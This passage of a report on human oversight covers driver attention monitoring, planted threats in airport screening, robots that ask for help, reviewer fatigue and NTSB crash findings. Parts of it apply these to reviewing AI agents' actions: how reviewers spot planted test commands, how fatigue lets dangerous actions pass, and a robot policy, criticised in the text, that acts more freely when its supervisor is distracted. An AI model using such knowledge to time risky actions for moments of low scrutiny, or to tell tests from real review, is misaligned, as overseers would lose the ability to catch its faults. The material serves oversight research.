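This is 1 bit at a belief of 0.5 and 0.47 bits at 0.9. The car predicts reactions by modeling the other driver as picking whatever action best serves a set of goals, such as keeping up speed and avoiding collisions. Sadigh and colleagues learned the weights of these goals from people's driving in a simulator, then made a "distracted" driver model by reducing the weight on avoiding collisions. The car searches for moves after which the two models would behave most differently. It also weighs its ordinary driving goals, so it keeps avoiding collisions while it probes.

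Eight people aged 21 to 26 then drove in a simple simulator with a steering wheel and pedals. In some runs they paid attention to the road, and in others they played a game on a phone. The researchers compared the probing car with one that only watched. Across both kinds of car, the average estimated probability that the driver was attentive was 0.66 for attentive drivers and 0.34 for distracted ones. The probing car's estimates were more accurate in both conditions. When the driver seemed distracted, it also returned to its own lane, braked less, or backed out of the junction.

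The direction of the result is plausible, but eight participants are too few to estimate how large the improvement would be on the road. The reported F statistics, above 1,000, suggest that the analysis counted many moments from each run as separate evidence, which overstates certainty just as treating neighbouring camera frames as independent does. Sadigh and colleagues also assumed that a driver's state stays fixed, although they note that probing might turn a defensive driver into an aggressive one. They didn't test whether people accept being probed. A later paper, *Active Probing and Influencing Human Behaviors Via Autonomous Agents* (2023), also reports that probing beats passive learning, but it tested this only in simulation and also kept the human model fixed.

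A probe can yield information and still have no value, if no answer would change what the system does. At a belief of 0.2, the question from the earlier example would yield 0.26 bits, compared with 0.42 bits at 0.6. But it has no value at 0.2, because the car falls back whatever the answer. A system that maximises information would keep asking such questions.

Physical probes also carry a risk, because braking in front of someone is most dangerous when that person is distracted. A car could test its own driver more gently by drifting slightly and harmlessly within the lane, which an attentive driver would correct. Unlike a spoken question, this would test whether the driver notices a problem unprompted. But the driver would also learn that some drifts are tests, a problem airport security has long dealt with.

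### Planted threats in airport baggage

X-ray machines at many airports occasionally insert a picture of a gun, knife or bomb into the image of a passenger's bag, a method called threat image projection. Route Fifty's *Is that a gun or just a security test?* (June 2000) described its introduction in the United States, where aviation officials hoped that random fictional threats would make screeners more diligent. They also wanted a record of how screeners responded.

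Real threats are so rare that airport screeners would get almost no practice or feedback from them alone. Planting fake ones makes threats more common, which helps screeners detect them, and gives immediate feedback on each one. *Examining Threat Image Projection Artifacts and Related Issues* (2018) describes the plants as both raising attention and measuring detection. The measured hit rate therefore applies to screeners who expect plants. An airport that certified its staff with fake threats and then stopped planting them could expect their hit rate on real threats to fall below the certified rate.

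The method also depends on screeners not recognising planted threats as fake. Some have reported finding them because the image looked artificial. Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2025) warn in *Evaluating Artifact Effects in Threat Image Projection for X-Ray Baggage Screening* that screeners might search for signs of fakery and miss real threats, and that the hit rate would then measure how well they spot fakes.

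To find out how much this matters, the researchers took 600 planted images from a large European airport and had 83 of its screeners each judge 600 images in a simulated shift. A quarter of the images they judged contained a threat. Other screeners had already rated the planted images for two flaws. In a *placement* artefact, the threat seems to pass through another object, such as the heel of a shoe. In an *alignment* artefact, it lies at an odd angle to everything around it.

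Placement artefacts had no detectable effect. Alignment artefacts made threats easier to find, perhaps because an object at an odd angle catches the eye before the screener has identified it. According to the fitted model, screeners would miss such an image 6.5 percentage points more often without the artefact. About one plant in six had an alignment artefact, so removing all of these artefacts would raise the airport's overall miss rate by only about 1.1 points, from 11.7 to 12.8 per cent.

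Riz à Porta and colleagues conclude that screeners mostly look for threats rather than fakes. Screeners who relied only on alignment artefacts would find about a sixth of the planted fakes, but the airport recorded a detection rate of 88 per cent. This rules out screeners as a group relying only on artefacts, though a few could still depend heavily on them without changing the average much. The estimate also depends on the researchers' assumptions about which image features affect which, because it comes from correlations between features of real images.

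The choice of bag distorted the results far more than the artefacts did. When the researchers excluded images planted in uncluttered bags, the detection rate was about 10 points lower. A terrorist would presumably choose a cluttered bag, so the recorded 88 per cent overstates how well screeners would do against a real attack. Planting more of the images in cluttered bags would also reduce the artefacts, which appeared in 24 per cent of all planted images but only 6 per cent of those with at least medium clutter.

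Someone who plants harmful commands in an AI agent's approval queue faces the same problems. A reviewer may recognise a command as a test because it has nothing to do with the task or names a folder that doesn't exist. If the reviewer recognises a share *s* of the plants and always rejects those, then:

measured catch rate = *s* + (1 − *s*) × true catch probability

A reviewer who recognises one planted fault in six as a test, and catches half of all other faults, would score 58 per cent on the planted ones. If they recognised half the planted faults, they would score 75 per cent while being no better at catching real faults. Riz à Porta and colleagues describe a remedy in which threat images are combined with bag images in advance and people check the results for artefacts. This works only where the screener can't compare the image with the actual bag. An agent's reviewer usually can compare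 a command with the task, so the developer would have to alter one of the agent's own proposals instead of inserting an unrelated one.

### When a robot should ask for help

A system can ask for help before it gets stuck. Researchers at Michigan State University used a model of the person's trust to study when a robot should ask for help. In these studies, "reliance" means that the supervisor lets the robot carry on without interrupting, not that the system relies on oversight.

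In *Trust-Aware Assistance Seeking in Human-Supervised Autonomy* (Mangalindan, Rovira and Srivastava, 2024), people supervised a simulated robot arm that collected objects from grocery shelves. On each trial, the robot either asked the supervisor to steer the arm with a joystick or tried by itself, in which case the supervisor could interrupt and take over. On its own, the robot succeeded in 97 per cent of easy trials and 75 per cent of hard ones, where an obstacle blocked the direct path. The team scored 3 points for a success without help, 1 if the robot asked for help, 0 if the supervisor interrupted, and −4 for a failure.

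The researchers treated trust as a hidden state, either high or low, and estimated its behaviour with a version of the Baum-Welch algorithm. They recruited 39 students and dropped six, some of whom kept checking their phones or couldn't follow the instructions. According to the fitted model, supervisors let the robot carry on in 94 per cent of hard trials when their trust was high and in 43 per cent when it was low. The estimated probability of high trust rose with the trust people reported in surveys, which is some reason to call the hidden state trust.

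Under this model, the best policy is never to ask in easy trials, and to ask in hard ones unless the belief that trust is high exceeds about 0.73. In a single hard trial, an uninterrupted attempt is worth 0.75 × 3 − 0.25 × 4 = 1.25 points on average. After accounting for interruptions, this falls to 0.94 × 1.25 ≈ 1.18 when trust is high and 0.43 × 1.25 ≈ 0.54 when it is low. Asking is worth 1 point, so the two options are equal when the belief in high trust is 0.73. Because this single-trial threshold matches the policy's, any longer-term benefit of building trust seems to have had little effect.

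In the model, asking in a hard trial has an estimated 13 per cent chance of moving trust from low to high, but the standard error is 17 points, so the true chance could easily be zero.

The researchers then tested the policy on 20 new people and analysed data from 18. Each person did 40 trials with a robot that followed the policy and 40 with one that never asked. The median score was 84 with the policy and 69 without it, a difference unlikely to be due to chance. It is less clear how much of the gain comes from estimating trust. Based on the researchers' figures for expected rewards, a robot that asked in every hard trial would score about 76. Under the fitted model, knowing the supervisor's trust could add at most about 3.5 points to that. Comparing the policy with a robot that always asked would have been more informative.

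In a second study, Mangalindan and Srivastava (2024), in *Assistance-Seeking in Human-Supervised Autonomy*, gave the supervisor another job, keeping a cursor inside a moving ball. Eleven people provided data for a model of both trust and engagement in the tracking task, each on a scale of roughly 0 to 10. In hard trials, the model gives:

log odds of letting the robot carry on = 0.20 × trust + 0.40 × engagement − 2.7

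When trust is 7, a supervisor lets the robot carry on 67 per cent of the time if engagement in tracking is 5, and 91 per cent if it is 9. People absorbed in tracking interrupt less, so a system that records only interruptions could mistake their distraction for trust. Mangalindan and Srivastava also report an interruption rate of 9.5 per cent in this study, compared with 17.3 per cent in earlier work without the tracking task.

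Under the resulting policy, the robot always asks in a hard trial if engagement in tracking is below 5. Above that, it asks only if trust is low enough. In a test with five people, the median combined score was 65.75, against 57 for a robot that never asked, and interruptions fell from 23 to 16. Five people are too few to establish the size of the gain. Some of the drop in interruptions is automatic, because a supervisor can't interrupt a robot that has already stopped to ask.

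This policy is seriously flawed as a rule for safe oversight because it gives the robot more freedom as the supervisor pays less attention to it. The robot asks for help when the supervisor is watching it closely. When the supervisor is busy with something else, it makes hard attempts, which fail a quarter of the time.

The flaw comes from how the studies define success. An interruption scores 0 even if it prevents a failure that would have lost 4 points, and in the models the robot has the same 75 per cent success rate in every hard attempt that the supervisor allows. The models therefore can't represent a supervisor who interrupts only the attempts that are about to fail. This may be reasonable for collecting groceries, where needless interruptions are the main nuisance. For oversight, the designer would need to include the catch probability in the model and reward justified interruptions.

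### Reviewers who tire

Every question, planted item and approval request takes some of the overseer's attention, which can make the next one less effective. Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, simulates this for a program that checks an AI agent's actions and decides which to escalate, meaning to send to a human reviewer. It allows the rest automatically. In the simulation, the reviewer's reliability is the probability of catching a dangerous action:

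reliability = 1 up to the reviewer's capacity, then 1 − 0.02 × (reviews so far − capacity), but never below 0.2

With a capacity of 25, the reviewer catches every dangerous action in the first 25 reviews, but the catch rate falls to half by the 50th review and is a fifth from the 65th onwards. Turan applied this to 125 coding actions, 83 of which he had labelled dangerous enough to need approval or blocking. A language model scored the actions whose risk was less obvious.

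| Reviewer's capacity | Safest share to escalate | Dangerous actions that pass at that share | Dangerous actions that pass if all are escalated |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

The safest share of actions to escalate is below 100 per cent, because a reviewer who is sent too many is worn out by the time the dangerous ones arrive. But if the program escalates too few, it allows dangerous actions itself. Many dangerous actions pass even at the best setting because the set of actions is hard, chosen to include disguised and ambiguous commands, and the program can't separate safe actions from dangerous ones well.

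Turan says that he assumed the fatigue curve and didn't fit it to people, and that the result follows directly from the assumption. The result also depends on the order of the actions, because under this formula an extra review makes the reviewer less reliable only for later reviews. Escalating everything therefore does harm only because unimportant requests come before important ones. If the reviewer took the riskiest actions first, adding safer ones at the end would never increase the number of dangerous actions that pass. A single agent that needs each answer before its next step can't reorder its requests, but a team reviewing the work of many agents could.

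For other fatigue curves, escalating more actions improves safety as long as the number of dangerous actions under review rises by a larger factor than the reviewer's catch rate falls. Suppose a program escalates 100 actions, 10 of them dangerous, and the reviewer catches 90 per cent of the dangerous ones, or 9. If escalating another 100 actions adds 2 dangerous ones, the reviewer must catch more than 75 per cent of the 12 to improve on 9.

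Evidence from people supports a decline but not this particular curve. In Anthropic's test, testers blocked a much smaller share of the planted commands late in a session than early on, but even the early share was far below 100 per cent. Turan acknowledges that real reviewers make mistakes even when fresh.

Airport data suggest a much gentler decline. CASRA (2018), a Swiss centre for security research, describes a study of planted threats at working checkpoints. When workload was high, the hit rate fell by 2 per cent after ten minutes and then fell increasingly fast. Like Turan's curve, this one is flat at first and falls later. If the total decline stays small, however, escalating more would nearly always be safer. In laboratory studies, by contrast, the vigilance decrement is steepest at the start.

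These figures are hard to combine because the airport study measures load in minutes and Turan measures it in reviews. Shift limits don't resolve this either. According to the thesis *Measuring and Maintaining Performance in X-ray Baggage Inspection at Security Checkpoints*, European Union rules let screeners inspect images for only 20 minutes at a time, but little is known about how their performance changes over that period.

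The pace of the work may matter as much as the amount. In *Optimal Fidelity Selection for Human-Supervised Search* (Gupta and Srivastava, 2023), 100 participants, in five groups of 20, looked for mines in underwater videos that piled up in a queue. Once per video, a green light turned red and the participant had to press a key. The researchers used reaction time, mines found and false alarms to infer whether workload was normal or high. Responding to the light takes only one keypress, but it adds slightly to the workload being measured.

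In the fitted model, people under high workload found a much smaller share of the mines than people under normal workload when videos ran at triple speed, but a similar share at the slower speed. People under high workload were also more likely to return to normal workload at the slower speed. Turan's simulated reviewer never recovers, so this recovery is evidence against applying his formula to a whole day of work with breaks.

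Gupta and Srivastava then let a POMDP choose the speed from the length of the queue and the estimated workload. Groups using it scored 26.5 per cent more than groups that chose the speed themselves. When both kinds of group could also hand videos to a less accurate automatic detector, the advantage was 50.3 per cent. The score subtracts points for a long queue, so people didn't necessarily find that many more mines. Still, the system used an estimate of a person's state to improve results with real people, which Pant and colleagues had shown only in simulation.

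Alerts can also lose their effect because too many are false. If a driver is rarely inattentive, a buzzer that sounded at every "off" reading would mostly interrupt them when they were already watching, which would give them good reason to ignore it. A designer deciding whether a question or alert is worth the interruption should also consider its effect on later ones, which is probably the hardest part to measure.

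### Highlighting instead of interrupting

A display can direct attention without demanding a reply. The drone program by Klößner and colleagues tracks what the overseer last saw and learns when to highlight a reading on the screen. During training, it receives a penalty for every difference between the drones' actual state and what the simulated person knows, plus a fixed penalty of 500 for each highlight in each time step.

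The program is penalized 100 for each step in which a person wrongly believes that a rotor works. Highlighting the rotor for one step is therefore worthwhile if it leads the person to look at it more than five steps sooner. The program has to learn this by trial and error, because the benefit of highlighting arrives later than the penalty for it.

Klößner and colleagues simulated where the person looks using a model of visual attention that they had adjusted with eye movements from people monitoring drones. The model takes a picture of the display and estimates the probability that the person will look at each reading next. Highlighting a reading raises its probability, but the simulated person may still look elsewhere.

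In one example, a drone flew into dangerous wind just as a failed rotor began working again. The program highlighted the rotor. The simulated person looked at the wind speed first and then at the rotor, and the program removed the highlight. The wind was still dangerous, but the program never highlighted it because the person had already seen it. A fixed rule that highlights every critical reading for five seconds would have needlessly drawn attention to the wind and might have led the person to miss the rotor.

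The program also failed to highlight some critical events when a highlight would probably have helped. Its behaviour depends heavily on the size of the penalty and on the gaze model. If the model underestimates how often people look at highlights, the program learns not to show them. The results so far are qualitative and come from a few simulated situations.

Highlighting suits an overseer who is watching the screen but has too much to look at. It does little for someone who has left the desk or is asleep, and the system can't detect whether the highlight worked unless it also tracks the person's eyes. A question that the reviewer must answer is still worth the interruption before an AI agent runs a command that can't be undone.

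## Testing the whole arrangement, and what cars on the road have shown

A car with an accurate attention estimator can still be unsafe, because the car may respond to the estimate too late, the driver may ignore the alert, or the software may rely on the driver to catch faults that hardly anyone could catch in time. A developer therefore has to test the driver, the estimator, the alerts and the fallback together, and count how often a fault gets past all of them.

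### A test in five steps

1. *Score the estimator on new people.* The developer should report both error rates for each group the camera may read badly, such as people who wear glasses.
2. *Measure the time spent in false reassurance.* This means comparing the estimator's output, second by second, with a better source, such as raters who can see both the driver and the road.
3. *Stage faults and count the catches,* with the alerts and the fallback switched on.
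4. *Compare with no monitoring.* Half of the drivers, chosen at random, use the same car with the alerts and fallback switched off.
5. *Repeat after weeks of ordinary use,* when people have got used to the car and its alerts.

In the second step, the developer should report the longest spells of false reassurance as well as the total. Two systems might each give 72 seconds of false reassurance in an hour, one in 36 spells of 2 seconds and the other in a single spell, during which a car at 100 km/h travels 2 kilometres. The third step is necessary because raters will still miss drivers who daydream with their eyes on the road.

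Each missed fault in the third step also shows which part to repair. If the estimate was high when the driver missed the fault, the estimator failed. If it was low and the driver ignored the buzzer, the alert failed. If it was low and the car carried on at full speed without an alert, the designer set the reliance rule badly.

The fourth step matters because a monitor can make people watch less. A driver who expects a warning whenever they look away for long may feel free to do so more often. The comparison measures the net effect, which the estimator's accuracy doesn't show.

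### How much 60 staged faults can show

Suppose 60 drivers each face one staged fault and all of them catch it. If drivers in general miss a share *m* of such faults, the chance of seeing no misses is (1 − *m*)^60. This drops to 5 per cent when *m* is 4.9 per cent, so the 95 per cent upper bound on the miss rate is still about 5 per cent. Dividing 3 by the number of faults gives nearly the same bound.

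For the car with 10 faults per 1,000 hours, a miss rate of 4.9 per cent means an uncorrected fault about every 2,000 hours. A single miss among the 60 would raise the bound to 7.7 per cent. Tighter bounds take many more drivers:

| Upper bound on the miss rate | Staged faults needed, with no misses |
|---|---|
| 5% | 59 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |

These figures assume that the results are independent. If the developer instead recruits six drivers and stages ten faults for each, the drivers will soon start to expect faults. Some drivers may also be consistently better than others at catching them. In the extreme case, where each driver catches every fault or misses every fault, the trial has only six independent results and the bound is 39 per cent.

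Comparing two groups is even harder. A developer would need about 280 drivers in each group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting that a monitor cuts the crash rate from the 28 per cent on the Volvo test track to 18 per cent. A developer can reach these numbers much more easily with planted items in an AI agent's approval queue, provided the items are spread over many reviewers.

### Putting the classifier's errors into a model

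No developer can repeat a trial of this size after every change to a buzzer or a threshold. Between trials, a designer can calculate how the parts should work together. The Safe-SCAD controller of Calinescu and colleagues treated the classifier's answer as the driver's true state. Calinescu, Imrie and colleagues (2024), in *Controller Synthesis for Autonomous Systems With Deep-Learning Perception Components*, remove that assumption. Their method, DeepDECS, has three stages:

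1. Run the classifier on test data and count, for each true state, how often it gives each answer. The resulting table is a confusion matrix.
2. Take a Markov chain of the driver, car and controller that assumes a perfect classifier. Add the classifier's answer as a separate variable, drawn with the probabilities in the table, and let the controller act only on that answer.
3. Use a model checker to calculate the expected risk and nuisance for each candidate controller, and keep the best of those that stay within the limits.

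The two-state driver from earlier gives a small example, with the same chances of lapsing (5 per cent) and recovering (10 per cent, or 50 with a buzzer) in each 10 seconds. The buzzer sounds after every "off" reading. In the long run, lapses and recoveries balance, so:

share of time inattentive = lapse probability / (lapse probability + average recovery probability)

If the classifier misses 20 per cent of inattentive moments, the average recovery probability is 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.42. The driver is then inattentive 11 per cent of the time (0.05/0.47). The last column uses the earlier catch probabilities of 0.9 for an attentive driver and 0.2 for an inattentive one.

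| Arrangement | Time inattentive | False reassurance per hour | Catch probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| No monitoring | 33% | None | 0.67 |
| Perfect classifier | 9% | None | 0.84 |
| Classifier misses 20% of inattentive moments | 11% | 1.3 minutes | 0.83 |
| Classifier misses 80%, perhaps because of sunglasses | 22% | 10 minutes | 0.75 |
| Classifier misses 20%, but the buzzer now brings back only 20% of drivers | 22% | 2.6 minutes | 0.75 |

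The bottom two rows have the same catch probability but need different repairs. In the last row, the buzzer has lost most of its effect, as it might after some weeks. A developer who retested only the classifier would miss this problem. The classifier's false alarms give drivers a reason to ignore the buzzer. If it wrongly flags 10 per cent of attentive moments, the buzzer in the third row sounds needlessly about 32 times an hour.

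The row for the perfect classifier gives the upper limit for any camera, because Calinescu and colleagues prove that a controller working from an imperfect classifier can't achieve anything that one with perfect information couldn't. If the safety case here needs a catch probability of 0.87, no camera will be good enough, and the designer has to improve the alerts or rely less on the driver.

### DeepDECS and driver attention

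Calinescu and colleagues applied DeepDECS to a level 3 car, using three levels of driver attention and three kinds of alert: a light, a sound and a vibration. They set limits on the expected risk and nuisance over a 45-minute trip. No controller designed on the assumption that the classifier was always right met both limits, but the search found some that did when it included the classifier's confusion matrix.

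The controllers improved further when they could account for how trustworthy each answer was. The researchers tried two checks. One accepts an answer if the network's calibrated confidence is at least 0.8, and the other accepts it if no small change in the sensor readings could alter it. Each check splits the test data into accepted and doubtful answers, with a separate confusion matrix for each. The controller can then act more cautiously after a doubtful answer.

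For driver attention, the confidence check helped much more than the robustness check, and using both was barely better than using confidence alone. This is a useful correction to Safe-SCAD, which had planned to rely on robustness. Both checks are quick enough to run in a car, since together they took about a tenth of a second on an ordinary laptop.

The guarantee is only as reliable as the test data, which came from the small DeepTake simulator study and included questionnaire answers that a car wouldn't have. The researchers don't mention splitting the data by driver, so the same people may appear in both the training and test sets.

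Another weakness is that the chain treats the classifier's errors as independent from one reading to the next. If the classifier misses 20 per cent of inattentive moments at random, the chance of five misses in a row is 0.2^5, or about 1 in 3,000. If it instead reads most drivers perfectly but misses every inattentive moment in the fifth of them who wear a certain kind of sunglasses, the average error rate is the same, but the chance of five misses in a row is 1 in 5. A model built from the average would greatly underestimate how often the classifier misses long spells of inattention.

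### Separate tables for separate conditions

A designer can reduce this problem by measuring the classifier's errors separately in each condition. In *Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception*, Watson, Alur and colleagues (2025) illustrate the method with a network that helps steer an aircraft along a taxiway. The network estimated the aircraft's heading correctly for 91 per cent of images taken in bright light and 54 per cent of those taken in the dark. An error rate pooled from both sets would be too high for bright light and too low for the dark.

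Their method first calculates two things for a stretch of fixed length in each condition: the chance of an error from each starting state, and the chance of finishing in each of the other states. It then joins the stretches:

chance of an error over both stretches = chance in the first + sum over states of (chance of leaving the first stretch in that state × chance of an error in the second from there)

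Repeating this gives a result for a whole journey, such as ten minutes in daylight followed by five in a tunnel. When nobody knows the order of conditions in advance, another rule gives an upper bound on the chance of an error that holds for any order. For a driver camera, the conditions might be bare eyes, sunglasses and low sun. The designer still has to think of the right conditions and collect enough data in each.

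Any such result holds only while the error rates stay the same. *Online Controller Synthesis* gives the example of a robot that must avoid collisions. With the original error rates, the modelled chance of completing a move safely was 93.5 per cent. In new conditions, the robot's network recognised only 8 per cent of impending collisions instead of 95 per cent, and the modelled chance with the same controller fell to 78.8 per cent. In simulations with unfamiliar inputs, relying on the unrepaired network was less safe than guessing at random. These tests were severe because the researchers had deliberately trained the network on a tiny part of the possible inputs.

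They restored most of the lost safety by comparing the network's predictions with what happened next and retraining it when its accuracy dropped. This is much harder to do for attention. Software can detect within seconds whether a collision followed, but no fault occurs on most journeys, so there is no evidence of whether the driver would have caught one. The developer therefore has to collect newly labelled recordings and stage new faults.

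### Tempe, 2018

Crashes show how these arrangements fail in use. In March 2018, a car that Uber was testing struck and killed a pedestrian crossing a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was driving itself, with an operator in the driver's seat to supervise. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates serious transport accidents, examined the crash.

According to the NTSB, the operator was looking towards the bottom of the centre console, where she had put her phone. She looked up about one second before the impact, and steering began 0.02 seconds before it. The car was then travelling at 39 mph (63 km/h), or about 17 metres per second.

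The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) found that the operator's phone had distracted her throughout the trip, which is the kind of lapse a camera detects most easily. The crash came about 19 minutes into her drive, which would fit the usual timing of the vigilance decrement, but the distraction had begun earlier.

Uber relied heavily on its operator but had no effective way to make sure that she was watching. METRO Magazine reports that the car's factory-fitted collision warning and automatic braking were off while the automated system was driving. Roads & Bridges' *NTSB determines probable cause of Uber automated test vehicle crash in Arizona* lists the company's contributions to the crash as inadequate risk assessment, ineffective oversight of its operators and a lack of adequate measures against complacency.

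### San Antonio, 2024

Six years later, two fatal crashes happened in cars that did monitor the driver. The NTSB's *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026) examines them. Both cars were Ford Mustang Mach-Es using BlueCruise, a level 2 system that lets drivers take their hands off the wheel on certain mapped highways. A camera on the steering column estimates where the driver is looking, and the car gives an alert if the driver looks away from the road for more than 5 seconds straight. Even a 0.2-second glance at the road restarts the count.

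On the night of 24 February 2024, one of these cars, a Ford, was travelling at 74.7 mph (120 km/h) on a motorway in San Antonio, Texas. Another vehicle had stopped ahead in the same lane. A car between them changed lanes just in time, but the Ford hit the stationary vehicle and killed its driver. Neither the Ford's driver nor its software had braked or steered to avoid the collision.

The monitor recorded where the driver looked during the last five seconds:

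| Where he looked | Seconds |
|---|---|
| Centre screen | 1.4 |
| Road | 0.4 |
| Centre screen | 1.6 |
| Road | 0.4 |
| Centre screen | 1.0 |
| Road | 0.2 |

In one recorded fatal crash, the driver looked at the road for 1 second out of 5, but the system classed him as attentive throughout, with medium to high confidence. The camera had correctly recorded his glances at the screen, so the false reassurance came from the system's rule for classifying attention. A rule about single glances would also have missed the pattern, because each glance was shorter than the 2-second maximum that US guidelines recommend for in-car devices.

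The car had alerted him 29 and 8 seconds before the crash. Each time, he looked back at the road long enough to restart the count, and the software discarded the evidence that he had been looking away. The two-state filter described earlier would have kept some of that evidence, so one brief look at the road would not have restored a high estimated probability that he was paying attention.

The NTSB concluded that the driver looked away for 14 to 20 of the last 30 seconds before the crash. That period should probably be slightly longer, because an alert 29 seconds before the crash was triggered by a glance that began at least 34 seconds before the crash, and most of that glance falls outside the 30 seconds. Over the last 35 seconds or so, he was still looking away about half the time. Investigators concluded that monitors need to assess the pattern of glances over a longer period.

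### Philadelphia, 2024

Eight days later, another Mach-E hit two stationary cars in Philadelphia, killing both of their drivers. It was travelling at 72 mph (117 km/h) through roadworks with a limit of 45 mph (72 km/h). The monitor recorded the Mach-E's driver as looking towards the windscreen throughout the last five seconds. A photograph from its camera, taken 2 seconds before the impact, shows her facing forward with her eyes open and a rectangular object in one hand.

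Investigators suspected that the object was a phone, so they put a volunteer in the same position in a similar car and asked him to look at a phone in his line of sight to the road. The monitor consistently recorded him as looking through the windscreen. The experiment shows that the driver could have been reading her phone without getting an alert, but it doesn't prove that she was. Unlike the San Antonio failure, this one came from the measurement itself. Adding up glances over a longer period wouldn't help if the system records a look at a phone as a look at the road.

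The driver was also impaired by alcohol, and cannabis may have made her impairment worse. The monitor was designed to detect only distraction, so it could have missed this even if it had worked perfectly. The NTSB repeated an earlier recommendation that new vehicles be able to detect when a driver is impaired by alcohol.

### What the cars left to their drivers

Both crashes also exposed a weakness that no driver camera could fix. Hands-free driving worked up to 80 mph (129 km/h), but Ford had designed the car's adaptive cruise control, which keeps a set speed and distance, not to slow down for stationary vehicles when the car was travelling above 65 mph (105 km/h). The company was concerned that the system would misidentify signs and bridges as stopped cars and brake for no reason.

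Automatic emergency braking was a possible backup, but Ford told investigators that it wouldn't expect current systems to respond in such conditions. Avoiding a stopped car at night and at high speed therefore depended almost entirely on the driver. Ford did not specifically state in the owner's manual that the cruise control would not respond to stationary vehicles when the car was travelling above 65 mph.

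Victor and colleagues staged much the same situation on a test track, and some drivers crashed even though they were watching the road. A monitor that kept every driver's eyes on the road would probably prevent some crashes like these two, but not all.

The NTSB therefore asked Ford to detect short distractions that add up over time, and to distinguish looking at the road from looking at an object in front of it. Beyond the camera, it asked Ford to keep emergency braking on whenever BlueCruise is in use, and to limit speeding. Drivers could previously turn off emergency braking and continue driving hands-free, and could set the speed-limiting version of cruise control up to 20 mph above the speed limit.

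Two crashes can't show how often the monitor fails, because investigators don't study the trips where an alert made a driver look up in time, and nobody knows how many of those there were.

### Safeguard ratings and crash rates

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, an independent body funded by US insurers, published its first ratings of the safeguards in partly automated cars in March 2024. Of 14 systems, it rated 11 poor, two marginal, one acceptable and none good. The institute considered whether each system monitors the driver's eyes and hands, how quickly its alerts escalate, and whether the system works with the seat belt undone or emergency braking switched off.

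Euro NCAP, the European programme that gives new cars their safety stars, requires a camera that tracks the eyes or head for its top ratings. According to the NTSB, it also requires the system to detect repeated glances away from the road that add up. The San Antonio driver's glances illustrate why this is needed. Programmes like this give manufacturers a reason to improve, but they mostly test whether a system responds to a specified behaviour, so a top score doesn't show how many faults real drivers catch after a month with the car.

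The NTSB cites studies of everyday driving which found that drivers do more unrelated tasks, and look away for longer, when partial automation is on than when they drive manually. Most of this research compares automation with manual driving, so it can't isolate the effect of a driver-monitoring camera. To measure that, researchers would need to compare drivers using the same automation with and without monitoring.

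Crash statistics can't settle the question yet either. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which regulates vehicle safety in the United States, requires manufacturers to report certain crashes involving level 2 systems, but they can report only the crashes they know about. Ford learned of the San Antonio crash about two weeks later, from the driver's post on an online forum. The NTSB concludes that NHTSA's data are probably incomplete and that reporting differs between manufacturers.

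This makes comparisons between companies misleading. Suppose two manufacturers' cars each have 100 crashes. One manufacturer learns of 90 because its cars report them automatically, while the other learns of 30. The first would appear three times as dangerous. Calculating a crash rate also requires the distance driven with the system on, and a fair comparison has to account for people using these systems mostly on motorways, where crashes are rarer per kilometre anyway.

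### Sleeping drivers and the Tesla investigations

In September 2026, US Representative Raja Krishnamoorthi asked the Transportation Secretary to act on the misuse of Tesla's driver assistance. As Claims Journal's *House Democrat Urges US Action Over Sleeping Tesla Drivers* (2026) reports, his letter cited 43 videos collected by NBC News, 17 of them from 2026, that appear to show people asleep in the driver's seat of moving Teslas. Tesla says its systems require fully attentive drivers. In 2023, it recalled about 2 million vehicles to improve its checks on attention.

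If the videos are genuine, they show that a driver can sleep for at least a short time while the car keeps going. They don't show how often this happens, because people film and share the striking cases. The count for 2026 can't establish a trend, since it also depends on how many people use the system and how many post videos. It would be more informative to know how long each car took to respond to its sleeping driver, but a short clip may begin after the driver fell asleep and end before the car reacted.

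Krishnamoorthi also asked whether NHTSA had tested Tesla's safeguards with the cabin camera blocked or the driver trying to interfere with it. It is reasonable to include these conditions in any test, because a monitor that works only for cooperative drivers will fail for some of the drivers who need it most.

In October 2025, the federal regulator NHTSA opened an investigation of 2.9 million Teslas with the system the company calls Full Self-Driving, after more than 50 reports of traffic violations and a series of crashes. In March 2026, it escalated a separate investigation, covering 3.2 million cars, because it was concerned that the system may fail to detect problems or warn drivers in poor visibility.

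The visibility investigation is about what the car can perceive outside and whether it warns the driver when its view is too poor. In the failure-rate formula, poor perception raises the fault rate, while poor driver monitoring leaves the catch probability low. The two problems can make each other worse, because fog that hides an obstacle from the car also gives the driver less time to react. But a finding about how well the cameras work in fog would not show whether Tesla's driver monitoring is adequate.

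### What the rules require, and what they leave unmeasured

The European Union now requires distraction warnings in new vehicles, and UN Regulation 171 requires level 2 cars to give the graded response described earlier. For level 3, Calinescu and colleagues note that the UN rules allow up to 30 seconds to detect that a driver has become unavailable. A car at 60 km/h travels 500 metres in that time. A delay that long may be acceptable at level 3 but would be far too slow at level 2.

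A car can meet requirements like these without anyone knowing how many faults its drivers catch. To find out, a regulator could ask for tests that stage faults with ordinary owners, including some who have used the car for several weeks, and compare the results with those from the same car without monitoring. It could also ask how much time drivers spend in false reassurance.

The United States has no federal performance standard for driver monitoring, and the NTSB says one is urgently needed. The country also does not require cars to record when partial automation was on or which alerts the driver received. In San Antonio, the module that should have stored most of the automation data recorded nothing about the crash, and investigators needed Ford's help to establish that BlueCruise was in use.

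The NTSB had asked for such records in 2017. In 2024, NHTSA increased the time that US crash recorders must cover from 5 seconds to 20, but it did not add any data about automation, and in 2025 it dropped a plan to consider doing so. The European Union already requires new passenger cars to record the state of their safety systems for the 30 seconds before a crash. With a record of that length, investigators could see a pattern of short glances like the one in San Antonio if the car also recorded where the driver was looking.

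Most requirements for cars remain in vehicle legislation, but the review of AI agents comes under different law. Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires providers to design high-risk AI systems, such as some of those used in hiring or credit decisions, so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand a system's limits, stay aware of the tendency to rely on it too much, and override or stop it.

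Those are mostly conditions for good oversight, and the article sets no minimum catch probability. A company could train its reviewers about over-reliance and give them a working stop button, yet never learn that they approve most of the harmful proposals they see. The company could find this out by planting known-bad items in the queue, but Article 14 does not specifically require it.
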